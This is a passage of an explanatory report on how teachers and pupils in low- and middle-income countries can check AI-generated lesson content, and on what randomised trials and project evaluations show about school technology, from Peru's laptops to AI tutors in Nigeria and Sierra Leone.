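# Overseeing AI content tools where end users have little capacity to check outputs

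## Why teachers and pupils often cannot check what an AI tool gives them

Content tools are programs that use a generative AI model to write teaching material: lesson plans, explanations, stories, exercises, test questions. In low- and middle-income countries many of them run inside WhatsApp, since teachers there usually have a phone and seldom a computer. Charities and start-ups run many of these tools, and governments have begun to take them up. Nigeria's Teachers Registration Council, for example, planned to send AI-written lesson plans to teachers nationwide, as Adam and Lester (2025) report in *How Is AI Upgrading Teachers' Roles in Low- and Middle-Income Countries?*

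AI tools make mistakes, and policy papers tend to give the job of finding them to the end user, the teacher or pupil who receives the output and acts on it. Adam and Lester ask teachers for "critical professional discernment". *Exploring AI's Disruptive Promise for Education Systems in Low- and Middle-Income Countries* (Srinivasan and Twinomugisha, 2025), a World Bank case study, recommends training teachers to evaluate AI content for accuracy. Both are sensible requests, but they depend on teachers having something to check the content against.

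The question belongs to an older field, ICT4D (information and communication technologies for development), which covers the use and study of digital technology in poorer countries. Projects usually start with a pilot, a small first run with close support and often outside money. A scale-up then extends the project to many schools under ordinary government management, though Srinivasan and Twinomugisha note that few digital tools get that far. Besides plain failure, evaluators look for two kinds of harm, dependence and deskilling. Dependence is reliance on a tool, supplier or donor that leaves a school worse off if the support stops. Deskilling is losing a skill, or never acquiring it, because a tool does the work. It can make checking harder, since a teacher who no longer writes lesson plans may lose the practice needed to judge them.

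The best evidence on whether a tool helps pupils learn comes from randomised trials, in which researchers assign pupils, classes or schools to the tool by chance so that they can attribute later differences between the groups to it. Srinivasan and Twinomugisha cite a trial with 1,035 students in Ghana, in which an AI maths tutor raised scores by 0.26 standard deviations, a measure of how spread out the scores are. If scores follow the usual bell curve, that gain lifts a pupil from the middle of a group of 100 to about 60th from the bottom. The gain is an average over many pupils and exercises, so the tutor could still give a wrong answer in any one exercise.

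### Correctness and value fit

Content is correct if its facts and answers are right and it matches the official syllabus and textbook. theTeacher.AI, a WhatsApp chatbot for teachers, once sent a teacher in Sierra Leone a message stating that the Dead Sea is the saltiest body of water on Earth, but some smaller lakes and ponds are saltier. *Could AI Leapfrog the Web?* (Björkegren, Choi and colleagues, 2025) reports at least three confirmed errors, including this one, in a random sample of 100 of the chatbot's answers. The chatbot ran on GPT-3.5 Turbo at the time. A newer model, GPT-4o mini, got all three right, so a tool's error rate can change whenever its developer changes the model.

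Content has value fit if its language, examples, norms and teaching style suit the people who will use it. Another teacher asked the same chatbot for a story for class one, the first year of primary school. At the start of the reply, a girl named Lily finds a magical book in a treasure chest in the forest and decides with friends to write an animal encyclopedia. The story makes no false claims, but it has no connection to Sierra Leone, and a six-year-old in a village school may never have come across an encyclopedia. Some teachers would call this a fault, and others would enjoy a story from far away. Anyone with a good reference book can settle the Dead Sea question, but judging whether the Lily story suits a class takes somebody who knows the children.

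### From the teacher's message to the classroom

In one real conversation with theTeacher.AI, a teacher asked for a grammar lesson on punctuation and capital letters. The teacher wanted it to last an hour and ten minutes with a five-minute break, and to include fun examples and sample texts that marked the correct punctuation. The same message gave the codes of the curriculum items, "B7111" and "B71111". The teacher then asked for an example starter activity and flashcard sentences for a game called "capital or not".

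Before such a message reaches the model, the software adds a system message, which contains standing instructions written by the developers. In theTeacher.AI, the developers instruct the model to use short, simple English, give advice that works without much technology, avoid false information, and add a caveat where the answer is uncertain. The last two instructions may help a little, but they give the model no source to compare its answer with. A fault in the standing instructions affects every answer, and only the developers can find it. The version that Björkegren and colleagues describe mentioned teachers with few resources but not Sierra Leone.

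theTeacher.AI passed only the conversation and its standing instructions to the model. The model had no syllabus in which to look up the curriculum code "B7111", so it could only guess the meaning from the surrounding words. Other tools do fetch documents. *Teacher-AI Collaboration for Curating and Customizing Lesson Plans in Low-Resource Schools* (Dennison, Ahtisham and colleagues, 2025) studies one of them, Shiksha copilot, which serves government schools in the Indian state of Karnataka. Its software turns images of the state textbooks into text, cuts the text into passages, and adds the relevant ones to each request, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation. This ties the lesson plan to the right book, but it can also introduce errors, such as a misread page or a passage from the wrong chapter. A developer can find these errors by comparing the passages with the book, but a teacher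 who sees only the finished plan has no sign that anything went wrong.

Before a model answers a teacher's request, developers can test it with a benchmark, a fixed set of questions with a scoring rule, or with an automatic grader, an AI model that scores another model's outputs against set criteria. Both methods test only samples, which would not normally include this particular grammar lesson. theTeacher.AI sends its answer straight to the teacher's phone. In Shiksha copilot, 23 curators, who are teachers with expertise in their subjects, review a shared stock of structured lesson plans before anyone else can use them. These plans are detailed guides to what the teacher does in each part of a lesson. The curators mostly fixed formatting, but they also found wrong answers to multiple-choice questions often enough to take extra care with test items.

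Even expert review is uneven. One curator changed nothing, while another changed about one block of content in six, and individual habits explained far more of the variation between curators than the subject did. Teachers could also get AI content that curators had not reviewed. They could generate whole question papers on request, a kind of material in which curators had found wrong answers, and 146 "power users" could have the AI write entirely new plans.

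Pakistan's capital, Islamabad, took a more centralised approach, in which one supplier provided AI-written lesson plans to teachers in 341 public schools, according to EdTech Hub, a research partnership that evaluated the programme. A mistake in one of those plans can reach thousands of classrooms, but correcting it at the source fixes it for all of them. If a teacher instead has a chatbot write a new plan and misses a mistake in it, probably nobody else will ever check it.

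The teacher is often the last adult who can stop an error, and sometimes the only one. The grammar teacher's flashcards would go straight to pupils. A pupil with a textbook might notice that a card contradicts it, but might not say so. An examiner may mark the mistake wrong months later, with no way to trace it to a flashcard.

### What a check requires

The three errors that Björkegren and colleagues confirmed differ in how hard they are to catch. One answer claimed that English has no two-letter words and then listed some in the next sentence, so an attentive reader could catch the error from the text alone. Another wrongly rejected a simple Excel formula, which a teacher with a computer could have tested. The Dead Sea claim is fluent, consistent and close to what many people believe, so a teacher must already know it is wrong or look it up.

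Checking an AI tool's output first requires subject knowledge. Sierra Leone does not measure what its teachers know, but it does record their qualifications. The Ministry of Basic and Senior Secondary Education's *2025 Annual School Census* (2025) found that a quarter of teachers had no training and that 65% were qualified for the level they taught. Qualifications are a rough proxy for knowledge, and many untrained teachers know basic punctuation. The figures matter more for a class-six teacher who covers every subject and asks the chatbot about topics they are unsure of.

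A teacher who does not know the answer needs a trusted reference. The ministry counted one core English or maths textbook for every two pupils in primary and junior secondary schools. In science and social studies three or four pupils shared one. Just 7% of schools had a working library. Online sources are out of reach in most buildings:

| Schools in Sierra Leone | With electricity, older data | With electricity, 2025 | With internet, older data |
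|---|---|---|---|
| Primary | 5.6% | 18% | 0.6% |
| Junior secondary | 17.5% | 38% | 3.0% |
| Senior secondary | 33.7% | 53% | 7.8% |

The older figures are UNESCO data that Mullan and Taddese (2020) reprint in *EdTech in Sierra Leone*. Björkegren and colleagues quote the senior secondary numbers, rounded to 34% and 8%, as if they held for all secondary schools. Electricity has spread since then, but internet access has barely changed, and only 3% of all schools had it in 2025.

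According to the same census, 91% of schools are within reach of a mobile network, which is why a chatbot works there. But a connection that can load a chatbot's answer may be too weak to load the web pages needed to check it. Björkegren and colleagues measured an average of 0.8 kilobytes for a chatbot reply and 2,499 kilobytes for a page from a web search, about 3,100 times as much. One such page costs roughly a quarter of a US cent at local prices, so for a single look-up the slow connection and small screen are probably worse obstacles than the price. Good local references exist online, but they can be long. When a teacher asked how to teach fractions to class six, one of the matching search results was the education ministry's book of maths lesson plans. It ran to some 50,000 words in a file laid out for printing, compared with 123 words for the chatbot's answer.

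Teachers also have little time to check. Sierra Leone has 37 pupils for each teacher and 58 for each qualified one. In Karnataka, teachers used to need 45 to 90 minutes to write up a plan in the required format, and most needed under 15 with the tool. Checking every plan against the textbook would use up much of the time saved. Three in five users made all their plans for the term on a single day, and many teachers said they could not find time on ordinary school days.

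Knowledge of the language is the one requirement for checking output that teachers often meet better than developers do. Shiksha copilot's plans started in English, and a model translated them into Kannada, the state language. Kannada-speaking curators changed 94% of the content blocks in the 26 translated plans that Dennison and colleagues analysed. One translation had "glasses" where the lesson meant "mirrors", an error that a Kannada speaker would notice at once but a developer who reads only English would miss. Local readers are needed most for low-resource languages, which have little digital text for training and testing AI models. In Sierra Leone the chatbot writes in English, the official language, while Krio is the lingua franca and many people speak Temne or Mende. Teachers there mostly cope well with English, but their youngest pupils may not.

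Finally, a teacher who finds a fault needs somewhere to report it. One training brochure for theTeacher.AI advises teachers who don't like an answer to ask for alternatives, a simpler or shorter version, or more detail, or to reword the request. This advice doesn't explain how to check a fact or give a contact for reporting mistakes. A teacher who follows it may well get a better answer, but the developers won't learn about the fault. Karnataka's teachers, by contrast, had four mentors, each responsible for about 250 of them, whom they could reach by WhatsApp, by phone and in person.

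There are reasons for more confidence in teachers. Björkegren and colleagues regard them as skilled at weighing what they read, and note that the chatbot is one input among many. In Karnataka, teachers edited only 1.5% of their plans on the platform, but interviews suggested that many adapted the plans in their heads as they taught. Still, the interviews mostly describe teachers fitting a lesson to their class, which is different from noticing a wrong fact. Newer teachers, who presumably need the plans most, also followed them more closely.

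### Lessons as credence goods

Economists call a product a credence good if the buyer cannot judge its quality even after using it. A car owner who pays for a new part, for example, may never know whether the old one was broken. Michael Darby and Edi Karni added this category in 1973 to two others: goods that buyers can judge before they pay, such as a shirt by its colour, and goods they can judge once they have used them, such as a meal by its taste. *Contesting fake news* (2025) defines credence goods as those with attributes that "remain undetected even after consumption", which suits lesson content well. *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty* (2025) applies the idea to expert services such as medical advice, for which people increasingly turn to AI.

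Using a lesson plan shows a teacher only some of its qualities. The teacher learns whether it saved time and whether the class enjoyed it, but not whether the Dead Sea is the saltiest body of water, because the lesson goes equally well either way. High satisfaction ratings are therefore good evidence that a tool is convenient but weak evidence that its content is correct. A geography graduate can easily judge the Dead Sea claim on sight, but for a colleague without that background it is a credence good, meaning something whose quality the user cannot judge even after using it.

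The usual remedy is an outside check. *Trademark Search, Artificial Intelligence and the Role of the Private Sector* (2026) cites the economist Cathy Wessells, who argues that consumers generally trust an independent third party more than the producer's own claims. But certification works best when every item is alike. A content tool writes a new text for each request, so a certifier can vouch for the process or a sample of texts, but not for the particular lesson a teacher will use.

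### How many errors reach the class

A simple formula shows what depends on the user's check:

errors reaching class = plans × error rate × (1 − share caught)

All the figures in this table are invented, to show how the formula behaves.

| Plans | Error rate | Share caught | Errors reaching class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 3% | 20% | 240 |
| 10,000 | 3% | 90% | 30 |
| 10,000 | 1.5% | 20% | 120 |
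| 10,000 | 3% | 80% by a reviewer, then 20% of the rest by users | 48 |

With the same tool and model, a school system whose users catch 20% of errors lets through eight times as many as one whose users catch 90%. A developer who pilots the tool with well-equipped teachers and then extends it to schools without books can therefore badly underestimate how many errors will get through. Halving the tool's error rate reduces uncaught errors as much as raising the share caught from 20% to 60%.

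The last row is probably too optimistic. It assumes that users catch the same share of the errors the reviewer missed, but those errors are likely to be the plausible ones that are hardest to see. The formula also gives every error equal weight, though a wrong answer key does more damage than a stray comma, and it leaves out the mistakes teachers would have made in their own plans.

The error rate and the share of errors caught are both hard to observe from a distance. A teacher who spots a mistake will often write the correct version on the blackboard without reporting the mistake, so the developer's records look the same as if nobody had noticed. An absence of complaints is therefore consistent with a tool that makes no errors, but also with the first row of the table.

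## Randomised trials of school technology, from laptops to AI tutors

Because so few complaints reach developers, governments and donors often judge a school tool by its effect on test scores. They reason that if pupils with the tool learn more than pupils without it, its errors can't be doing much harm. Economists made this comparison in randomised trials of school technology well before chatbots arrived, and those older trials help in interpreting the new ones.

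### One Laptop per Child

In 2005 a team at the MIT Media Lab announced a cheap, sturdy laptop for children in poor countries. The team promoted it as a "$100 laptop", but governments paid about $200. Forty countries joined the programme, One Laptop per Child, and Peru took the most machines, about 902,000. Each came with about 200 e-books and 39 applications, including a word processor, a calculator, educational games and sections of Wikipedia.

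A lottery decided which rural primary schools in Peru would get a laptop for every pupil. *Laptops in the Long Run* (Cueto, Beuermann and colleagues, 2025) followed 531 schools from the lottery for ten years. In the 296 schools that won, almost every pupil had a laptop by the end of 2009. The other 235 schools had almost none until 2011, when the government began sending them laptops too.

Julian Cristia and other economists had already studied a separate group of 320 schools from the same lottery and found no effect on test scores or enrolment after 15 months. Because teachers may need years to work out how to teach with laptops, Cueto and colleagues tested whether the results improved over a longer period. They found no evidence of this. Relative to pupils elsewhere, second-grade pupils in laptop schools did no better on the national exam in 2016 than in 2009. Over the whole period, the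 data rule out an average gain of more than 0.05 SD in maths or 0.03 SD in reading. Pupils from laptop schools were also no more likely to finish primary or secondary school or to enter university.

If anything, the laptops may have slowed some pupils down. The share of pupils who moved up a grade each year was one percentage point lower in laptop schools than in the others, where it was 87%. VoxDev's *One Laptop per Child* (2025), an article by the researchers, reports that this difference only just reaches the 10% level of significance after a correction for multiple testing. The correction is needed because a study that measures many outcomes is likely to find a few that look significant by chance.

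The versions of the study differ most on this point. The working paper, *Laptops in the Long-Run* (Cueto, Beuermann and colleagues, 2024), reported that laptop pupils were less likely to finish school on time, by 2.2 percentage points for primary and 3.1 for secondary, but warned that neither effect was significant after the correction. A short brief for policymakers, *Do Children Benefit from Personal Laptops in the Long Run?* (Beuermann, Cristia and colleagues, 2025), then listed the delays among the main results without that warning. The headline result of the 2025 version of the study, which followed the brief, is that laptops had no significant effect on completing either level. An official who read only the brief would conclude that laptops hold children back, which the data don't establish.

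In 2013 the team surveyed teachers and pupils in 140 of the schools. Pupils' skills with the laptop itself were 0.4 SD higher. Their skills with ordinary PCs improved much less, and their internet skills did not improve, which is unsurprising because the laptops were offline. They scored no better on an overall index of language, memory and reasoning tests.

Teachers' digital skills did not measurably improve, including their skill with the laptop itself. Every teacher in the laptop schools was meant to get a 40-hour course, but only about 63% reported any training, compared with 28% in the other schools. Teachers in the laptop schools used computers in class for only 0.8 hours a week more than other teachers, who used them for 3.7 hours. This is a concern for plans to train teachers to evaluate AI content, because spotting a wrong fact in a fluent lesson plan is a different skill from operating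 a laptop and hardly easier.

### Software that adapts to the pupil

Peru handed out a device and left schools to find a use for it, whereas adaptive software is designed for a specific use. It estimates a pupil's level from their answers to some questions, then picks the next exercises from a bank of thousands.

*From Chalkboards to Chatbots* (De Simone, Tiberti and colleagues, 2025) cites a trial of such software in India by Karthik Muralidharan and others. Middle-school pupils who won a place in an after-school programme gained 0.37 standard deviations in maths and 0.23 in Hindi over four and a half months. Trials in Cambodia, China, Ecuador and El Salvador also found gains.

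The Indian pupils also got extra hours of guided study, and the Peruvian pupils didn't, so we can't conclude from these trials that software works and hardware doesn't. Cueto, Beuermann and colleagues (2026) note in *The Effects of the One Laptop per Child Program in Peru* that where technology has raised scores in developing countries, it has often come with added teaching time and guidance. They think much less is known about using technology in ordinary lessons.

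The exercise bank matters for oversight because a subject expert can check it once, before release, and every pupil then sees checked exercises. An AI tutor writes its explanations as it goes. De Simone and colleagues count this as an advantage, since writing thousands of graded questions is expensive. It does avoid that expense, but it also leaves no bank for an expert to check in advance.

### Gemini in Sierra Leone's maths lessons

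Google's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) describes a trial of an AI tutor during ordinary lessons. The trial included 1,763 pupils aged 13 or over, in 48 maths classes at 12 junior secondary schools in Sierra Leone. Within each school and grade, the researchers randomly assigned about half the classes to use Guided Learning, a setting in which the Gemini chatbot mostly asks questions and gives hints instead of giving answers. The other classes had normal lessons.

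Teachers in both groups had a day's training before random assignment. Teachers stayed in charge of the Gemini lessons, writing the opening prompts, putting question starters on the blackboard and introducing the topic. Pairs of pupils then worked through it with the chatbot on a shared tablet or computer, the class discussed what they had found, and the teacher summed up. Google asked for two of the four lessons each week to follow this format for eight weeks, or 12 hours in all.

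Pupils in the Gemini classes scored 0.258 SD higher at the end than pupils in the other classes (95% confidence interval 0.027 to 0.488). The results are therefore consistent with anything from almost no gain to a very large one.

There are some reasons to expect the true figure to be lower. The Gemini classes started about 0.17 SD behind. Comparing final scores alone gives a gain of 0.216 SD, which is not statistically significant, but the result becomes significant once the analysis accounts for starting scores. This adjustment is standard and fair to classes that started behind, but a result that depends on it is fairly weak. The trial was also small for its purpose. *Rapid Evaluation of the Impact of Gemini Guided Learning* (Khawar, Ogando Portela and Valdes Aspillaga, 2025), the plan registered before lessons began, aimed for an 80% chance of detecting a gain of 0.257 SD. Scores turned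 out noisier than the plan assumed, so only an estimate above roughly 0.23 SD would have counted as significant. Trials this small relative to the noise in their scores tend to overstate an effect when they find one.

Stronger pupils gained more. Google's estimates imply a gain of about 0.45 SD for a pupil who began one SD above average in maths, and about 0.05 SD for a pupil who began one SD below. Google acknowledges that this is the opposite of what it wants. Gemini classes in grade 8 gained about 0.35 SD, while those in grade 7 finished 0.08 SD behind their comparison classes. The grade 7 estimate is uncertain because only 16 of the 48 classes were in that grade, but the overall average still hides a group in which the tool showed no benefit. Pupils' initial reading scores did not predict how much they gained, even though weak reading seemed a likely reason for the smaller gains and some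 teachers complained about it.

Six weeks into the trial, on 18 November 2025, Google replaced Gemini 2.5 Pro with Gemini 3.0 Pro, which pupils used for the last three weeks. Google deliberately kept its normal update schedule because any school would face the same changes. This makes the trial more realistic, but the 0.258 estimate averages over two models, and a ministry that adopts Gemini will be using a later one.

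### An after-school chatbot in Benin City

De Simone and colleagues ran a trial in Benin City, in Nigeria's Edo State. First-year senior secondary pupils at nine public schools came to the computer lab after school, up to twice a week for six weeks in June and July 2024, to practise English with Microsoft Copilot, a chatbot that then ran on GPT-4. They worked in pairs. Teachers gave them an opening prompt for each session, kept them on task, and warned them at the start that the chatbot could make things up.

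A lottery among pupils who had signed up assigned 657 to the programme and 671 to a comparison group. The programme pupils scored 0.31 SD higher on the final test, but that test included questions about AI and digital skills, which the comparison pupils had less reason to learn. On the English questions alone, the programme pupils scored 0.24 SD higher. They also scored 0.21 SD higher on the school's own end-of-year English exam, which is probably more persuasive evidence because the exam covered much more than the six weeks of the programme.

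Many pupils never took the final test, though. De Simone and colleagues have scores for 422 of the 657 programme pupils and only 337 of the 671 others. If the two groups lost different kinds of pupils, the lottery no longer guarantees a fair comparison. The researchers estimated how far this could distort the result and found a positive effect even in the worst case they considered.

*From Chalkboards to Chatbots* also reports results with each school left out in turn. Without Idia College, which had about a third of the pupils, the gain falls to 0.16 SD. The paper attributes this to the smaller sample, but a smaller sample mainly makes an estimate less certain and doesn't usually halve it, so the programme may have worked much better at Idia College than elsewhere. San Martin and Sajid (2025) reran the paper's code for the World Bank and reproduced every table and figure. Their check shows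 that the calculations are right, but not whether the design supports the conclusions.

The comparison pupils were offered no extra sessions, though some attended the chatbot sessions anyway, mostly in the first weeks, which would tend to shrink the measured gain. Programme pupils attended 72% of their sessions on average, or about 13 hours of additional English. De Simone and colleagues doubt that the hours alone explain the gain, since human tutoring usually achieves little in groups of about 30, the size used here. Their argument is reasonable, but a comparison group in an after-school English club without a chatbot would have settled the question, and they recommend including one in future trials.

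Other trials of AI tutors have had mixed results. De Simone and colleagues put the gain from the Ghanaian maths tutor at 0.36 SD, higher than the 0.26 SD that Srinivasan and Twinomugisha give. De Simone and colleagues also describe a trial in Türkiye by Hamsa Bastani and others, in which pupils practised maths with a chatbot over four sessions. The chatbot could help pupils with maths, but it could also harm their learning in the longer run if they used it as a crutch, which is close to deskilling. A version with instructions that protected learning did better. The Edo trial offers some evidence against deskilling, because the programme group still did better on a final test taken on paper, without the chatbot. But pupils took that test at the end of the six weeks, and De Simone and colleagues leave it to future studies to find out whether the gains last.

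### Turning SDs into years of learning

A gain of 0.3 standard deviations is hard for a finance minister to interpret, so some organisations express trial results as years of learning. The World Bank's *From chalkboards to chatbots*, a blog post of January 2025, described the Edo result as "nearly two years of typical learning in just six weeks". Google gives its own result as 1.2 to 1.7 years of extra progress.

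The conversion goes back to Evans and Yuan (2019), in *Equivalent Years of Schooling*. They used reading tests of adults in five low- and middle-income countries and compared people who had left school after different numbers of years. Each additional year of school went with 0.15 to 0.21 SD more reading skill. To convert a programme's gain, divide it by that figure:

years of learning = gain in SD ÷ gain in SD from a normal school year

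The smaller the normal gain, the more years the formula produces. Here is what it does to Google's 0.258 SD:

| Gain from a normal school year | 0.258 SD converts to |
|---|---|
| 0.50 SD (invented, a school system that teaches well) | 0.5 years |
| 0.21 SD (Evans and Yuan, upper figure) | 1.2 years |
| 0.15 SD (Evans and Yuan, lower figure) | 1.7 years |
| 0.03 SD (pace of the comparison classes in Sierra Leone) | 9 years |

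The last row uses data from the trial itself. Scores in the classes without Gemini rose by 0.007 SD in about nine weeks, or 0.03 SD over a 36-week school year. At that rate, the gain from 12 hours with Gemini equals nine years of maths, which isn't credible. The comparison classes' figure is far too uncertain to support that conclusion, and could easily be a few times larger or below zero. Where pupils normally learn very little, even a modest gain converts to years of schooling, and the large number mostly reflects how slow their ordinary progress is.

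Evans and Yuan measured adults' reading, so it is doubtful that their range applies to a maths test for 14-year-olds. People who stay in school longer may have been better readers to begin with, and Evans and Yuan say they describe potential gains and don't make a strict causal claim. The Edo figure of nearly two years is also based on the full test, which includes questions about AI, a subject that a typical year of Nigerian schooling presumably doesn't cover. The English gain alone converts to between 1.1 and 1.6 years using Evans and Yuan's range.

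De Simone and colleagues also project the effect of a full school year of the programme. Assuming that each additional session helps as much as the last, they estimate a gain of 2.2 SD for a pupil who attends every session. By the same conversion, that would be 10 to 15 years of schooling in one year. The sessions may well have kept helping through week six, as they report, which is a good reason to run a longer trial but weak support for a full-year projection.

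SDs can also mislead because they depend on how spread out the scores are. In a class where almost nobody can read, scores bunch together, and a tiny improvement shows up as a large effect in SDs. The Center for Global Development, a research institute, compares two reading programmes where ranking by SDs would lead a donor to pick the wrong one. The programme in Nigeria had a reported effect of 0.42 SD, which amounted to 1.5 more letters sounded out and a third of a word more per minute. The one in Colombia had a reported effect of 0.17 SD, but its pupils read eight more letters and five more words per minute.

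### Why pilots do better than ordinary schools

The trials that raised scores differ from Peru's laptop programme in several ways at once:

| Trial | Length | Extra study time | Gain in scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laptops, Peru | 10 years of follow-up | No | None found |
| Adaptive software, India | 4.5 months | Yes, after school | 0.37 SD maths, 0.23 SD Hindi |
| Copilot, Edo | 6 weeks | Yes, after school | 0.24 SD English |
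| Gemini, Sierra Leone | 8 to 9 weeks | No, during maths lessons | 0.26 SD maths |

The Gemini trial is the most useful one in the table for a ministry, because its pupils had no extra lessons. But they got tablets, pair work and a new lesson structure along with the chatbot, so the trial can't separate their effects.

The trial also had unusual support. Each of the 12 schools had its own field monitor throughout, who charged the tablets, helped when the internet failed and reported cancelled lessons. Google notes that voluntary use of new educational tools often stays at around 5%, but in this trial 69% of pupils reached the full 12 hours, and the average was about 15. Google estimates a gain of 0.016 SD per hour. If that rate held, pupils in an ordinary school who managed three hours would gain about 0.05 SD, too little for most trials to detect. Even with a monitor on site, nine teachers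 in Google's focus groups named internet or power failures as a problem.

The Edo trial had comparable help. Trained monitors recorded attendance and conditions at each session, and only schools with a computer lab took part. About half of the eligible pupils signed up, so the results cover only pupils who wanted to attend.

Short trials also miss what happens after novelty wears off and equipment wears out. From 2014, laptops in Peru's schools were breaking or going missing, a maintenance problem that a six-week pilot would not reveal. A tool's benefits can also grow over time. Cueto and colleagues cite a study by Leah Lakdawala and others of Peruvian schools that got internet access, in which the gain grew from 0.02 or 0.03 SD after one year to between 0.06 and 0.11 SD after five. That study didn't use a lottery, so its evidence is weaker, but it is a reason not to dismiss a tool after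 one disappointing term.

A trial in Kenya directly tested what happens when a different organisation runs the same programme. Bold, Kimenyi and colleagues (2018), in *Experimental evidence on scaling up education reforms in Kenya*, studied contract teachers, who are additional staff on fixed-term contracts without the job security of civil servants. Earlier trials had found that hiring them raised scores cheaply. The researchers randomly assigned 192 government primary schools across all eight provinces to three groups of 64. Schools in the first group got a contract teacher through World Vision Kenya, the local branch of an international charity, schools in the second got one on identical contract terms through the government, and schools in the third got none.

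Pupils in the charity's schools gained about 0.18 SD, while the effect in the government's schools was close to zero. Differences between the teachers explained little of the gap, and Bold and colleagues point to politics and administration. Four months after the trial began, the education ministry hired 18,000 contract teachers nationwide, and the national teachers' union demanded permanent jobs for them. Teachers in the government's half of the trial may then have stopped believing that their contracts depended on performance. Government schools also got fewer monitoring visits and paid their contract teachers later, and pupils gained less where salaries were late.

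These findings apply only partly to chatbots, since union membership and the risk of losing a contract affect teachers but not software. Bold and colleagues also point out that governments have scaled up some programmes well, such as deworming. The administrative findings are more relevant. An AI tutor in a Sierra Leonean school needs somebody to charge the tablets, pay for data and turn up when the connection fails. In the Gemini trial, staff from a charity, EducAid, did this work. They are also the people most likely to hear about a strange answer. If a government takes over a tool and cuts the visits, it could lose some of the learning gain and most of its chances to hear about errors.

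Unlike the Kenyan trial, the Edo and Gemini trials did not vary who ran the programme. A ministry therefore cannot use their results to separate the effect of the tool from that of a well-staffed project.

### Why a gain in scores does not show correct content

Even if a government-run AI tutor raised scores by a quarter of a standard deviation in every district, its content could contain many mistakes. A trial compares one way of teaching with another, and ordinary lessons have errors too. A tutor that gives pupils more practice, or keeps them at their desks, can raise average scores even if some of its explanations are wrong.

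The errors would also be very hard to see in the results. Suppose scores on a 40-question test have a standard deviation (SD) of six marks. If one pupil in ten learns a false rule from the tutor and loses one mark as a result, the average falls by a tenth of a mark, or 0.017 SD. Google's confidence interval is 0.46 SD wide. An error on a topic that the test leaves out does not affect the result.

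Test scores are no better at detecting problems of value fit. De Simone and colleagues sensibly wrote their prompts with names and customs familiar in southern Nigeria, but they didn't measure whether this made a difference. In Sierra Leone, a teacher took a screenshot when Gemini unexpectedly explained the laws of indices to a pupil in Krio. A maths test in December can't measure the quality of that Krio.

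Teachers in the Gemini trial were better placed than most to catch mistakes, since they planned the lessons and walked between the tables. But 12 of the teachers in the focus groups described learning from Gemini themselves. One had always told pupils just to "put a zero" in a number and learned from the chatbot that this zero is called a placeholder. The term is correct and learning it was a real benefit, but the teacher was relying on the tool and could not have told from experience if the term had been wrong.

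Google kept the chats, which totalled 113,344 messages, and had another Gemini model sort them by topic, by what pupils wanted and by tutoring style. The model labelled 76% of the tutor's messages as asking guiding questions and 2% as giving direct solutions. None of the categories covered whether the maths was right. Pupils shared tablets, so the researchers couldn't match chats to individual test scores or check whether pupils who got a wrong explanation did worse.

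## Project evaluations and case studies: what happens after the pilot

A trial with a monitor in every school usually ends before anyone has to replace a tablet or renew a data plan. Evaluators mostly find out what happens then by going back to the schools and asking.

### How project evaluations work

Evaluators usually start with documents, such as the funding proposal, the budget and the equipment logs. They then visit some of the schools to see what still works, and interview head teachers, staff and officials, often in groups. Many aid agencies judge every project by the same five criteria: relevance, effectiveness, efficiency, impact and sustainability.

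Evaluators using this method can establish that nobody has paid the internet bill, or that the one teacher who knew the password has moved to another district. They also collect people's reasons, which a trial rarely does. But without a comparison group, they can't show whether pupils learned more than they would have without the project, and interviewees may want to please an evaluator whose report could affect the next grant.

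Yim (2019), in *Information and communication technology for development (ICT4D) evaluation*, analysed 114 evaluation reports on aid agencies' projects, nearly half of them in education and training, and 108 journal articles. About 65% of the reports used qualitative methods and under 3% used quantitative ones, with most of the rest mixing the two. Four in five discussed a project's prospects, such as whether it would last. Two-thirds date from near the end of the project or later, but Yim does not separate evaluations made in the last month of a grant, which can only forecast whether the project will survive, from those made three years later.

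The reports were also written for a narrow readership. About 74% addressed the organisations that run projects and 56% the funders, but only 4% addressed the users. A teacher who told an evaluator about a faulty tool would therefore seldom find advice in the report on what to do about it.

### How many projects fail

Richard Heeks, who studies digital development at the University of Manchester, sorted projects into three classes and estimated the share of each. The book chapter *Evaluation of Outcomes/Impacts on Good Governance* (2014) reproduces the estimates, which Heeks published in 2003:

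| Class | What happened | Estimated share |
|---|---|---|
| Total failure | Nobody put the system into use, or users abandoned it at once | 35% |
| Partial failure | The project missed its major goals, or had serious unwanted effects | 50% |
| Success | Most groups involved reached their major goals without serious unwanted effects | 15% |

These percentages are a weak basis for judging school technology because they are estimates for e-government, such as computer systems in tax offices and land registries, and are more than 20 years old. The definitions are more useful, though "partial failure" is a broad category. It could include both a chatbot that saves teachers an hour a day but sends out wrong answer keys and a project that achieved almost nothing. A project's classification can also depend on when evaluators visit, since a system that everybody uses in its first year may be abandoned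 by its third.

Later reviews have not produced a better percentage. Nzuza and Siebörger (2025), in *Success and failure of ICT for economic development (ICT4EcD) projects*, write that ICT4D projects fail more often than they succeed, with little change over time. They cite a Delphi study, which gathers expert opinions over several rounds and does not count projects. Their own review looks for reasons for success and failure in 20 publications and deliberately leaves out education and healthcare. Their sample cannot give a failure rate.

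During the Covid-19 pandemic, governments hurried to build websites and apps for learning at home. UNICEF and EdTech Hub mapped 471 national platforms in 184 countries. *1 in 3 digital learning platforms developed during COVID-19 no longer functional* (UNICEF, 2022) reports that by December 2022 a third of the platforms built in the pandemic had shut down, gone out of date or lost some of their functions. The researchers checked such things as whether links worked and whether anyone had updated the content, but did not measure whether children learned anything. This is still firmer evidence than Heeks's estimates, because the researchers listed the platforms and checked them. National platforms have government backing, so small projects run by charities may well fare worse.

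### Design and reality

Heeks argues in *Most eGovernment-for-Development Projects Fail* that the wider the gap between what a project's designers assumed and the conditions on the ground, the more likely the project is to fail. Heeks calls this the design–reality gap. In *Failure, Success and Improvisation of Information Systems Projects in Developing Countries*, Heeks writes that the gap tends to be large when designers build a system for one country and install it in another, plan for orderly procedures in an organisation that runs on habit and politics, or put a system made for private firms into a public service.

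A lesson-planning chatbot can have all three problems at once. Its developers might assume that a teacher has a textbook, checks the plan against it and pays a monthly subscription. But the teacher may share one book with a colleague, want the plan mainly to show an inspector, and work in a school with no money for subscriptions. Heeks recommends bringing the design closer to local conditions, partly by letting local people improvise.

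Anyone who looks back at a failed project can find some gap between plan and reality, but successful projects have gaps too. The idea that these gaps cause failure can therefore be tested only if somebody rates the gap beforehand, and Heeks offers a step-by-step guide for doing that. The most common cause of failure that Nzuza and Siebörger identify, a lack of contextual understanding, has the same problem, because it comes from papers whose authors mostly knew how the project had turned out.

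### Why projects end with their grants

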